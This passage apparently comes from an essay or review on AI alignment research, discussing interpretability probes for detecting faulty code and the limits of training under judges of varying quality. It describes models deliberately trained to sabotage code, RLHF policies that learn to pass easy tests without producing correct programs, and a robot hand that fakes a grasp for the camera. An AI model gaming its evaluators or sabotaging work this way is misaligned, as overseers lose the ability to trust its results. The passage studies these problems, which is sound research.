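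The researchers had planted the secret in those models themselves, so they knew what to look for. Wen and colleagues tested a probing method that had detected faulty programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to sabotage code. On their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than chance. The probe may have had nothing to detect, since a policy rewarded for passing easy tests doesn't need to represent whether its program is correct. Likewise, a policy rewarded for how a robot hand looks on camera may never represent whether the hand is holding the ball.

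*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model under judges of varying quality, tells the model which quality applies, and then asks for behaviour that would satisfy an ideal judge. This assumes that what the model learns from the difference between weak and strong judges carries over to a judge better than any used in training. A robot hand trained first with one camera and then with two might learn to grasp the ball or to fake a grasp from both angles, and the judges in training would approve of either.
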